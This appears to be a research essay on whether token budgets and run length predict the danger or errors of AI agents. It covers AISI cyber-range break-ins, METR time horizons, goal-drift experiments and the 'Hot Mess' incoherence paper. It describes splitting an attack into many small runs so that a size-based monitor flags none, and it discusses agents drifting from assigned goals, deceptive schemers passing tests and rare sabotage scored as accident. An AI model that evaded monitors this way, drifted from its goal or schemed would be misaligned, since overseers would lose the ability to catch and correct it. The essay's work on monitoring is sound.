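The second premise needs less defence, but it doesn't cover every gain in the table. Solving more advanced mathematics problems with 10 million tokens is not in itself a threat to anyone. The gains make an agent more dangerous if they extend to harmful tasks, and developers have set their own thresholds for judging this. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical rating for cyber capability is by being able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

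Such ratings depend partly on tests, whose results depend on the compute budget, so a limit that is too low could put a model in the wrong class. AISI says the move from 5% to 30% in its illustration could cross a threshold that matters for decisions about risk. To that extent the argument is sound, and anyone certifying that a model is *not* dangerous should test it with a large budget.

Whether the capability does harm depends not only on the budget but also on the model's safeguards and the target. AISI runs its hardest tests with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, and a public user who gives the same model the same number of tokens may get a refusal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, judges that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" in an attacker's hands, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened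 targets.

### A better model with a smaller bill

The conclusion is harder to support when comparing different models. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from three OpenAI models' attempts at Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

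| Model | Completed runs solved | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the costs and times of the runs. The quickest, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

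Spending is a poor guide to danger across models. GPT-6 Astra spent about two and a half times as much as its successor, but the successor is probably the more dangerous of the two. Both models broke in every time, and the newer one did it faster and for less money, so an attacker with $429 could pay for one typical success with the older model or two with the newer. Cost depends on prices as well as on the work done, but the median time fell by even more than the median cost.

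GPT-5.6 Sol's failure doesn't show that a weak model will fail however much compute it uses. The amount the successful models used is no evidence of Sol's limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI itself acknowledges Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Sol may have lacked the ability, or its chance of success may have been lower than the other models' but still rising with compute. Only a test at several matched budgets could distinguish these explanations.

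Other features of the test limit how far its results apply to real attacks. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Both made the task easier for all three models, so they don't explain why two succeeded and one did not. However, Thesis9 notes that AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

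Newer models often need less compute per solved task, but not always. McFadyen and colleagues split progress between generations into reach (how many tasks a model can solve in at least two of its runs), reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how many output tokens a solution takes). Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis and reliability on five. Efficiency improved on four, most of all on the capture-the-flag tasks, but did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that each success cost about as much as with GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

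Even an uneven decline in the tokens needed for a task can make a fixed threshold unreliable. Suppose a company requires special supervision for agents that use more than 30 million tokens, because no model AISI had tested by then had completed The Last Ones on less. Once a newer model can do the same work with 10 million, the threshold misses the runs it was meant to catch, and the token count alone doesn't show that anything has changed.

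### Twenty-five cheap attempts

The budget per run also doesn't measure the combined risk of many runs. Suppose an agent with a budget of 2 million tokens has a 5% chance of completing a break-in, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. A monitor that flags only unusually large runs would not flag any of these attempts, since none uses more than 2 million tokens.

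The 25 attempts use 50 million tokens in total. In AISI's illustration, a single run using that many tokens has a 30% chance of success. Splitting the budget seems to more than double the danger, while each run looks trivial on its own.

Much of that advantage rests on the word "independent". A success rate of 5% across a set of tasks can arise in different ways. Every task might have a 5% chance of falling on each attempt. Or half of the tasks might have a 10% chance while the other half are beyond the agent. Or the agent might always solve one task in twenty and never solve the rest. A single attempt at each task gives 5% in every case, but repetition does not:

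| Attempts per task | Every task has a 5% chance | Half have a 10% chance, half have none | One in 20 is certain, the rest impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
| 25 | 72% | 46% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 5% |

So 72% is close to the best an attacker could hope for from blind repetition, and the true figure depends on how much luck is involved. An attacker who uses the logs of failed attempts to improve the next one could do better than the table's figures.

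McFadyen and colleagues tested splitting by comparing one long run that used a benchmark's full budget with ten runs of a tenth the size, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where the team counted any answer above the median score as a success. The gains were much smaller on the three benchmarks where an agent works step by step in a persistent environment, at 6 percentage points on TerminalBench and 3 each on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath.

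On those three, splitting the budget beat one long run only when the total was close to the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, this required at least 23 million tokens. With a smaller budget, one long run did better, because each of the ten short runs ended before the agent had made any progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

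The comparison did not include the cyber tests, but an attack on a network is more like the step-by-step benchmarks than a quiz. Limits on single runs therefore have some value that the 72% figure does not reflect. If an attack takes 30 million tokens of connected work, 15 separate runs of 2 million tokens will not complete it unless the attacker can carry progress from one run to the next. For short tasks that depend heavily on luck, a limit per run restrains very little, and the quantity to watch is the total compute spent across all attempts at the same target.

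An attacker with a fixed sum of money would want the token budget per attempt that makes success cheapest. AISI and Irregular measure this as cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when budgets are tiny, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as budgets grow, then rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. In the illustrative figures, attempts with a budget of 2 million tokens use 40 million tokens per success. Attempts with a budget of 50 million use 167 million, or somewhat less if successful runs stop early. The cheapest attack may therefore consist of medium-sized runs that would not stand out as large.

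### What the budget permits and what the run used

All of the evidence for the first premise concerns budgets, and none of it shows that a run that *used* more tokens was more dangerous than another run under the same budget. The experiments suggest something close to the reverse. When agents in the study by McFadyen and colleagues received feedback, a run ended as soon as it produced a correct answer. On TerminalBench, 66% of these runs ended that way, 21% ended because the agent kept repeating itself, and 13% ran out of tokens. Every run that ran out of tokens had failed, so an alarm triggered when an agent exhausted its budget would have caught only failed runs.

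Break-ins that end when they succeed should behave the same way. The larger budget allows late successes, including the 8% of AISI's tasks that took more than 10 million tokens, but an agent that gets in early stops early. GPT-6.2 Astra's $50 run on Zero Energy compromised the network as completely as its typical $168 run. If the simulated company had been real, the cheaper run would have given its defenders less time to notice.

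Someone deciding how much compute to allow an agent can use the curve directly, before the agent has done anything. On AISI's figures, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens gives one of the best models a fair chance at 14-hour hacking tasks instead of 2-hour ones. Someone monitoring how much compute the agent has used has much less to go on. If the run stops at 1 million tokens, the agent may have given up or finished an easy task. If the model is newer than the ones behind the curve, it may also have finished a hard one.

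## Do agents fail more often as tasks get longer?

On tests of software work, agents fail more often on longer tasks. The usual reasoning is that a task is a chain of steps, and one bad step can ruin the whole task. This reasoning is less well supported than the finding itself, and it takes several further assumptions to conclude that high token use is a warning sign.

### Length in human time

The best data come from METR, which gives agents self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and scores them automatically. For most tasks, METR also pays skilled professionals to do the same work. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. METR (2026) sets out the curve it then fits to each agent's results:

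success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. When an agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

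By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too short to measure the best models. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task was longer than 30 hours, and METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new task set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

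The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

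Horizons on everyday work may be far shorter than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, which Faisal gives as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and success criteria, and much real work doesn't. A company that used METR's horizons to decide which jobs need supervision could therefore leave agents unsupervised on jobs that are much too long for them.

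### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the chain of steps into a formula. Suppose that for every minute a person would need, the agent has the same chance p of making a fatal mistake, however far it has already got. It then completes a task of t minutes with probability (1 − p)^t. Let T be the length at which this probability is one half, so that (1 − p)^T = 1/2. Taking the T-th root gives 1 − p = 2^(−1/T), and therefore

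success rate = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks and has about a 1.15% chance of failing in each minute of human work. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the agent succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Its hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch given no failure so far, is constant. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the horizon, T, is the agent's half-life.

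The constant-hazard formula has one adjustable number, while METR's curve has two, but it fitted the early data about as well. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had measured 15 minutes, and the difference was within the margin of error. Ord proposed assuming a constant hazard until someone tested it properly, and suggested that agents are poor at recovering from their own mistakes.

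### A hazard that declines

Gus Hamilton did the test in early 2026, using the Weibull distribution, a standard curve for how long things last before they fail. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result in February. The new formula adds one number, k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the old formula. If k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls in proportion to (t/T)^(k − 1). With k at 0.7, for example, the hazard drops by about 19% each time t doubles.

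Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord found this consistency more persuasive than the fit, since an extra adjustable parameter always improves a fit. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values mean for an agent or person with a one-hour horizon. It includes 0.7 because the estimates vary between models.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.7 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
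|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 9% | 22% |

Success rates still fall with task length in every column, but a declining hazard makes the fall more gradual. Agents succeed less often than the constant-hazard formula predicts on tasks shorter than their horizon, and more often on tasks beyond it. Newer models have improved mostly because their hazard is lower throughout, while k has changed little.

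The choice of curve matters a great deal at the extremes. An agent with a one-hour horizon should complete 52-second tasks 99% of the time if its hazard is constant, but only three-second tasks if the Weibull's shape parameter, k, is 0.6. According to Ord, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. The data aren't sufficient to tell which is right. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better, but when METR tested the alternatives on tasks held out from the fit, the Weibull and most versions of its own curve did about equally well. Nobody can yet use these curves to predict how often an agent will fail at short, routine jobs, which are the ones people are most likely to leave unsupervised.

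### Why the hazard might decline

The data record only whether each run passed or failed, not when the fatal mistake occurred. The decline in the rate of fatal mistakes over a run is therefore inferred by comparing short tasks with long ones. Agents may become more reliable as they settle into a task, but several quite different causes would produce the same decline.

One explanation for a declining hazard is that some tasks are harder per minute than others, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of 15 minutes for half of the tasks and four hours for the rest. The agent then succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. Extrapolating from that figure with a single constant hazard gives 4% at four hours, but the true rate is 25%, because almost all the successes come from the easier group. The combined hazard declines even though no run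 becomes more reliable as it goes on.

METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation well. The model has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure on every task, the agent would succeed in six runs out of six on fewer than 7% of these tasks. So for most of them, the outcome depends mainly on the task itself and only slightly on luck at each step.

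Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty rises unevenly with task length. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. By contrast, an agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of 30 minutes would see its success rate drop from 95% to 50% between 2 and 30 minutes.

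Early dead ends are another possible cause. An agent that misreads the request or picks an unworkable approach has usually ensured failure within its first few steps, while one that starts well may have little left to get wrong. Agents also seem to fail some tasks that should be trivial, and these failures affect the fitted curves disproportionately. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. The fitted curve had become steeper because it no longer had to allow for failures on short tasks. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

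Recovery from errors would have a similar effect, since a mistake that an agent notices and repairs doesn't end the run. Humans' lower k might mean that people are better at recovering from mistakes. It might also come from pooling people of different ability, which flattens the curve just as pooling tasks of different difficulty does.

Errors in the task lengths probably affect the measured decline too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and relied on an expert's judgment of the length. METR thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. These errors put some easy tasks among the long ones and some hard tasks among the short ones, which makes success appear to fall more slowly with length than it does.

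Mixed difficulty has the most direct support of these causes. To the extent that it is the cause, an operator learns more from the kind of task an agent is doing than from how far along the agent is.

### From human hours to tokens

None of these curves includes token counts. A very high token count suggests a long task, which is more likely to fail, but among tasks of similar length, token count is only weakly related to human time.

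METR's runs also have a token limit, and its staff check whether the agent had enough tokens. An agent that fails because it reached the limit might have succeeded with more. In AISI's tests, larger token budgets lengthened the time horizon, so an agent with more tokens was less likely to fail a given task.

A task's length is fixed before the run starts, but token use grows as the run goes on. Suppose an agent with a one-hour horizon takes on a four-hour task, and its hazard falls during the run, with k at 0.7. Its chance of success is 16% at the start and 72% once it has done three hours' worth of the work without a fatal mistake. With a constant hazard, the chance would rise from 6% to 50%. Either way, a long run that is still on course has already got through most of its risk of failure, so the operator should find its high token count reassuring.

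The operator can't tell from the compute used so far whether a run is on course. An agent that has made a fatal mistake may carry on for hours without noticing, so an early failure uses little compute only if the agent recognises it and stops. A run that has used a lot of compute may therefore be nearly done or may have gone wrong at the third step, and these call for opposite responses.

### Unfinished work and harm

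The failures in METR's data are unfinished tasks, which usually harm nobody. If the task itself is harmful, though, the correction to Ord's formula is bad news, because it raises the estimated chance that an agent completes a long task. If an attack would take a skilled person eight hours and the agent has a one-hour horizon at that kind of work, a constant hazard gives the attack a 0.4% chance of success. With k at 0.7, the chance is 5%, about 13 times as high. The exact ratio is unreliable, because METR's tasks are not attacks on defended systems and the curves are least certain far from the horizon. Even so, the decline in success with task length is less reassuring than it would be under a constant hazard.

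The chain-of-steps argument works better for harmful acts that don't end the run. An agent can delete the wrong folder and still finish its task. If one action in 10,000 does this kind of damage, a run of 200 actions has about a 2% chance of including at least one. But twenty runs of ten actions have the same combined chance, so on this account the risk depends on the total number of actions, however they are divided into runs. The length of a run matters in itself only if the agent becomes more likely to do damage as the run goes on.

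### Drifting from the goal

Goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal its instructions set, would be a change of that kind. Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured it in a simulated investment fund (*Technical Report*, 2025). The agent was given a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and then traded shares over a series of quarters. In one version, emails and news articles nudged it towards a competing goal, such as profit, for 30 quarters, but never told it to change its goal. In another, the agent had to pursue the competing goal temporarily, as a means to its real one, and then switch back for ten quarters.

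The drift score compares each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its goal when undisturbed and 60% in the test, its score was 0.2. The highest possible score was 1, and an agent that moved closer to its goal scored 0. The team tested four models from 2024 and repeated each run with 20 random seeds.

All four models drifted from their assigned goal under pressure. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A sterner instruction to follow only the assigned goal significantly reduced drift in every case. The choice of instruction made more difference for stronger models than for weaker ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest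 setting.

In the version with the temporary goal, every model drifted more after spending longer on that goal. But the extra time both lengthens the agent's history and fills it with examples of the agent buying the wrong shares. Arike and colleagues found signs that agents increasingly continue the patterns in their context as it grows, so what the history contains may matter at least as much as its length.

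*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up, supports that reading. Researchers told more recent agents to maximise profit in a similar simulation, and the agents held to that goal well under pressure. But when given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct it. They went wrong without having done a long stretch of work themselves. A company could create the same situation by handing a task from a cheap model to a better one halfway through, and the better model's own token count would look ordinary.

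Drift in these experiments means buying shares that don't suit the assigned goal, which is a mild form of misconduct, and neither experiment measured harm. Resistance to drift is also not always good. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that an agent able to hold to a goal over a long run can also hold to a deceptive one.

An agent can also lose instructions during a long run when the scaffold summarizes the history to shorten it, as Codex does. If a user tells the agent partway through to leave the live database alone, and a summary omits this, the agent continues without the restriction. Suppose each summary has a 95% chance of preserving the instruction. The chance that it survives ten summaries is then about 60%. The 95% is invented, and the real figure will depend on the model that writes the summary and on how prominent the instruction was, but the chance of losing the instruction would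 grow with the length of the run, as the chain-of-steps argument supposes. The scaffold can prevent this by storing restrictions separately and adding them to every prompt. An operator can also check whether each summary includes the instruction, which is a more direct test than counting tokens.

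## What the length of a run says about its errors

If most runs of a job take an agent 40 turns and one takes 90, the best evidence suggests that the long run is usually not much more likely to be wrong, but that its mistakes are less likely to recur if the agent tries again. Run length identifies hard questions better than it identifies bad runs, and even for hard questions it is reliable only on the kinds of work where someone has tested it.

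### Two ways to be wrong

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) distinguished two ways an AI could be misaligned. It could steadily pursue the wrong goal, as in the thought experiment where a machine covers the Earth in paperclip factories. Or it could pursue no consistent goal and cause harm by acting incoherently, as people often do. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made this distinction measurable in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

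The method is to give a model the same question many times and average its answers. Bias is the distance between that average and the right answer. Variance is the spread of the individual answers around the average. Then

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

with variance and error each summed over all the questions before the division. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its average answer is right and every error is a stray.

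Two models might each answer ten four-option multiple-choice questions many times and get 30% of the answers wrong. Model A always answers seven questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other three. Model B answers every question correctly 70% of the time and spreads the remaining 30% evenly over the three wrong options. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and its error measured as the squared distance from the right answer. Each wrong answer then has an error of 2, so both models have an average error of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

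| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (same wrong answer) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B (scattered) | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.8 |

Model B's average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which gives a bias² of 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. A model can scatter its answers and still get a low score. If it never picks the right option and spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong ones, it scores only 1/3, because its average answer is also far from the correct one. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version of the measure based on logarithms of probabilities, but the squared version shows the same pattern.

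In coding tasks, the researchers recorded which of a task's automatic tests each run passed. If a model passes a given test with probability p, then bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so for a single test it equals p, the chance that a new run would pass the test after another run failed it.

### Splitting runs at the median

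Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and now well behind the best models. The questions came from GPQA (hard science), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench Verified (coding) and questionnaires about safety matters, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. On the science questions, the larger commercial models could give a probability for each option, which let them express doubt without switching answers.

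The team first sorted the questions by how long a model typically spent on them. Error-incoherence rose with length on every kind of task. But accuracy fell as length rose, so question difficulty could explain the result.

To hold difficulty fixed, the team then split each question's runs at their median length, measured by reasoning length for GPQA and number of actions for SWE-bench. On both benchmarks, the longer runs were substantially more incoherent than the shorter ones but about as accurate.

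For example, suppose an agent answers one question in 30 runs. Of the 15 shorter runs, nine end in the right answer and six in option B. Of the 15 longer runs, nine also end in the right answer, but two end in B, two in C and two in D. Both halves are 60% correct, but by the squared measure, error-incoherence is 0.60 in the shorter half and 0.73 in the longer half.

Whether a single run falls in the shorter or longer half does not indicate whether it is right. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that accuracy in repeated coding runs levels off as token use rises. Length does help predict what a rerun would do. In the longer half, a second long run more often disagrees with a failed first run, so repeating the job is more likely to expose a mistake.

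### A budget and a long run point in opposite directions

To test whether letting a model think longer makes its errors more incoherent, Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget on GPQA, using the settings that the companies offer. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Error-incoherence differed much more between naturally short and naturally long runs than between budgets.

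The results are compatible because a larger budget lets every run continue for longer, including those that were going well, whereas the longest runs within a given budget are a selected group. They are probably the runs in which the model rechecked an early step, tried a second method or went off track.

An invented example shows how both can hold. Half of a model's runs go smoothly and half hit a snag:

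| Budget | Smooth runs | Runs with a snag | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,000 tokens, 90% consistent | 4,000 tokens, 50% consistent | 70% consistent |
| Large | 4,000 tokens, 92% consistent | 8,000 tokens, 60% consistent | 76% consistent |

A run is "consistent" here if it gives the model's usual answer. Longer runs are less consistent under either budget, but the larger budget makes the model more consistent overall. A run of 4,000 tokens is a sign of trouble under the small budget but of smooth progress under the large one. An alarm with a fixed token limit would therefore start to flag good runs once someone raised the reasoning effort.

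It is less certain why a larger budget helps. Hägele and colleagues suggest that it gives the model more chance to correct its mistakes, but the companies don't publish how their settings work. As a sign of self-correction, the team counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher count went with higher error-incoherence.

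An experiment by Althoubi gives some support to the same contrast by comparing two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models wrote about 4.5 times as many tokens, and in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. For the smaller model on 500 mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. On average across the comparisons, the share of problems that the model got mostly wrong fell from 37% to 14%. Deliberately adding compute therefore made errors less common but made the remaining ones harder to catch by asking the model again.

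The favourable result applies only to budgets that a model can use or leave unused. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate. Researchers have also built tasks on which longer reasoning worsens performance.

Using compute to average answers from parallel runs also reduces incoherence. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers from Model B above would cut its variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5, using four times the compute. Total compute is therefore a poor guide to how erratic the errors are.

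### Accidents or the wrong goal

In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues read their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They add that a model can still coherently pursue a bad goal if its training rewarded that goal, so they think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

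Part of the argument is that each step of a run adds some randomness, which accumulates unless something corrects it. The researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Error-incoherence rose as the runs went on. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers take to mean that the models learned the right target before they learned to follow it reliably. The task is very simple, but in this experiment, at least, the researchers knew exactly what the models were supposed to pursue.

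The most detailed published criticism is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026). One of its objections is that error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not an error rate. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would score close to 1, but RobertM sees no reason to take that score as reassurance that the model won't pursue a harmful goal. At the other extreme, a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

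The objection is arithmetically correct, and it matters most when comparing easy and hard tasks. An agent might fail 100 of 1,000 short tasks, 50 of them systematically, and 400 of 1,000 long tasks, 100 of them systematically. The systematic share of failures would then halve from 50% to 25%, but the number of systematic failures would double. Something similar happened on GPQA, where both bias and variance increased on the questions that took longer, but variance increased faster. The median split is less affected because, if accuracy is about the same in both halves, a larger share of scattered errors should usually mean fewer systematic ones.

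RobertM's other main objection concerns deceptive schemers, models that behave well under test while waiting for a chance to pursue a goal of their own. Such a model could make ordinary, erratic mistakes on a benchmark and look harmless. One of the paper's co-authors replied in the comments on RobertM's post that a schemer fits the framework, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want, which is bias. But this is true only if the test gives the schemer a reason to act.

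The measure can also miss or misclassify rare harm. If an agent commits sabotage once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 30 runs has a 0.3% chance of including it. If sabotage did appear in one of the 30 runs and the agent passed the test in the other 29, error-incoherence would be 29/30, or 0.97, and the measure would classify the sabotage as an accident. The calculation uses only the outcomes, so it can't distinguish an agent that made one mistake from one that chose when to fail. Another commenter argues that the best player in a game such as poker would also score as highly incoherent, because it varies its moves on purpose.

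One of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team revised the summary and now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Another author defended the central result and argued that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. RobertM objected mainly to the claims about model size and future alignment, and accepted that the paper could honestly have reported a link between incoherence and task length.

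*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* disputes the interpretation of the median split. On many questions, a short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two options, while a long chain can make a plausible case for more. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. This is a fair objection to the claim that long reasoning makes a model erratic. It matters less to an operator, who can use the association between length and variation without knowing its cause, as long as it holds for the operator's tasks.

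### Length as a detector of wrong answers

Comparing a run with others of the same question takes many runs. A simpler method ranks answers to different questions by run length and treats the longest as the most doubtful. This worked well on Althoubi's mathematics problems. The AUROC ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 across the eight models on the set of 500 problems, and the highest value, 0.965, came from a smaller set of competition problems.

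These figures don't contradict the median split, because in a mixed set of questions, a long run is mostly a sign that the question was hard for the model. Hägele and colleagues found that human difficulty ratings for GPQA questions poorly predicted how long models reasoned, but that different models tended to reason longest on the same questions. Run length could therefore be useful to an operator who doesn't know in advance which jobs will be hard for a model.

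Length was a weaker signal of error on other benchmarks. Althoubi compared each model's AUROC on the 500 mathematics problems with its AUROC on a pool of four other benchmarks, two of competition mathematics and two of multiple-choice questions. The AUROC for length fell by between 0.079 and 0.220, and length was the only one of the four signals that got worse for all eight models. Gemma-3-27B had the highest AUROC for length on the original problems, at 0.929, and the lowest on the others, at 0.709.

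By a rough calculation, that loss would make an alarm based on length give many more false alarms. The calculation assumes that 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, that the alarm is set to catch half of them, and that the lengths of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale. With an AUROC of 0.929, the alarm would go off about 115 times to catch 100 errors. With an AUROC of 0.709, it would go off about 275 times to catch as many, so more than six in ten alarms would be false.

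Even this assumes that someone has reset the alarm for the new questions. A fixed token limit would do worse, because typical lengths differ so much between problem sets and between models. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged about 5,300 tokens on the 500 mathematics problems and 16,100 on problems from AIME, a harder competition, where it was still right 72% of the time. A limit of 10,000 tokens would be nearly twice the first average and well below the second. On the 500 problems, Gemma-3-27B averaged 771 tokens and Olmo-3-Think-7B averaged 6,105.

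*U-Space* reports a similar pattern with three newer models, which answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Across the benchmarks, the median wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right answer. But the lengths overlapped heavily, so length distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of only 0.686. Pooling the models also distorted the results on trivia questions, where the lengths formed two clusters because the models typically gave answers of different lengths.

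An AUROC of 0.686 is modest, but few of the alternatives did much better. Length slightly outperformed a method that draws ten answers to each question and measures how far their meanings differ, which scored 0.678. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, which by design left length almost no predictive value, the ten-answer method's score fell by just 0.018. Disagreement between answers therefore provides information that length doesn't, and a company that already draws several answers could use it. Combining signals doesn't necessarily help, though. Althoubi's fitted combination of six did no better than simple agreement between answers on benchmarks it hadn't been fitted to.

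An experiment in *U-Space* also shows that a run can be long without reflecting doubt. It gave Gemma 4 simple questions, such as the colour of snow, and filled the model's reasoning with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 20,000 tokens. The answer remained the model's top choice at every length. An alarm based on length would have rated the most padded answer the most suspicious, although only the amount of counting had changed.

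### Calibrating a warning for one kind of job

The evidence supports using length as a warning of error if the operator calibrates it on their own work. To do this, the operator collects past runs of one kind of job, all with the same model and settings, and checks which ones failed. Suppose the longest 40 of 400 such runs include 14 failures and the other 360 include 36. A run in the longest tenth then has a 35% chance of having failed, compared with 10% for the rest, which would justify checking long runs more closely. If the two rates are about equal, as they would be if the jobs were all equally hard and the median-split result carried over, the operator should stop using length as a warning.

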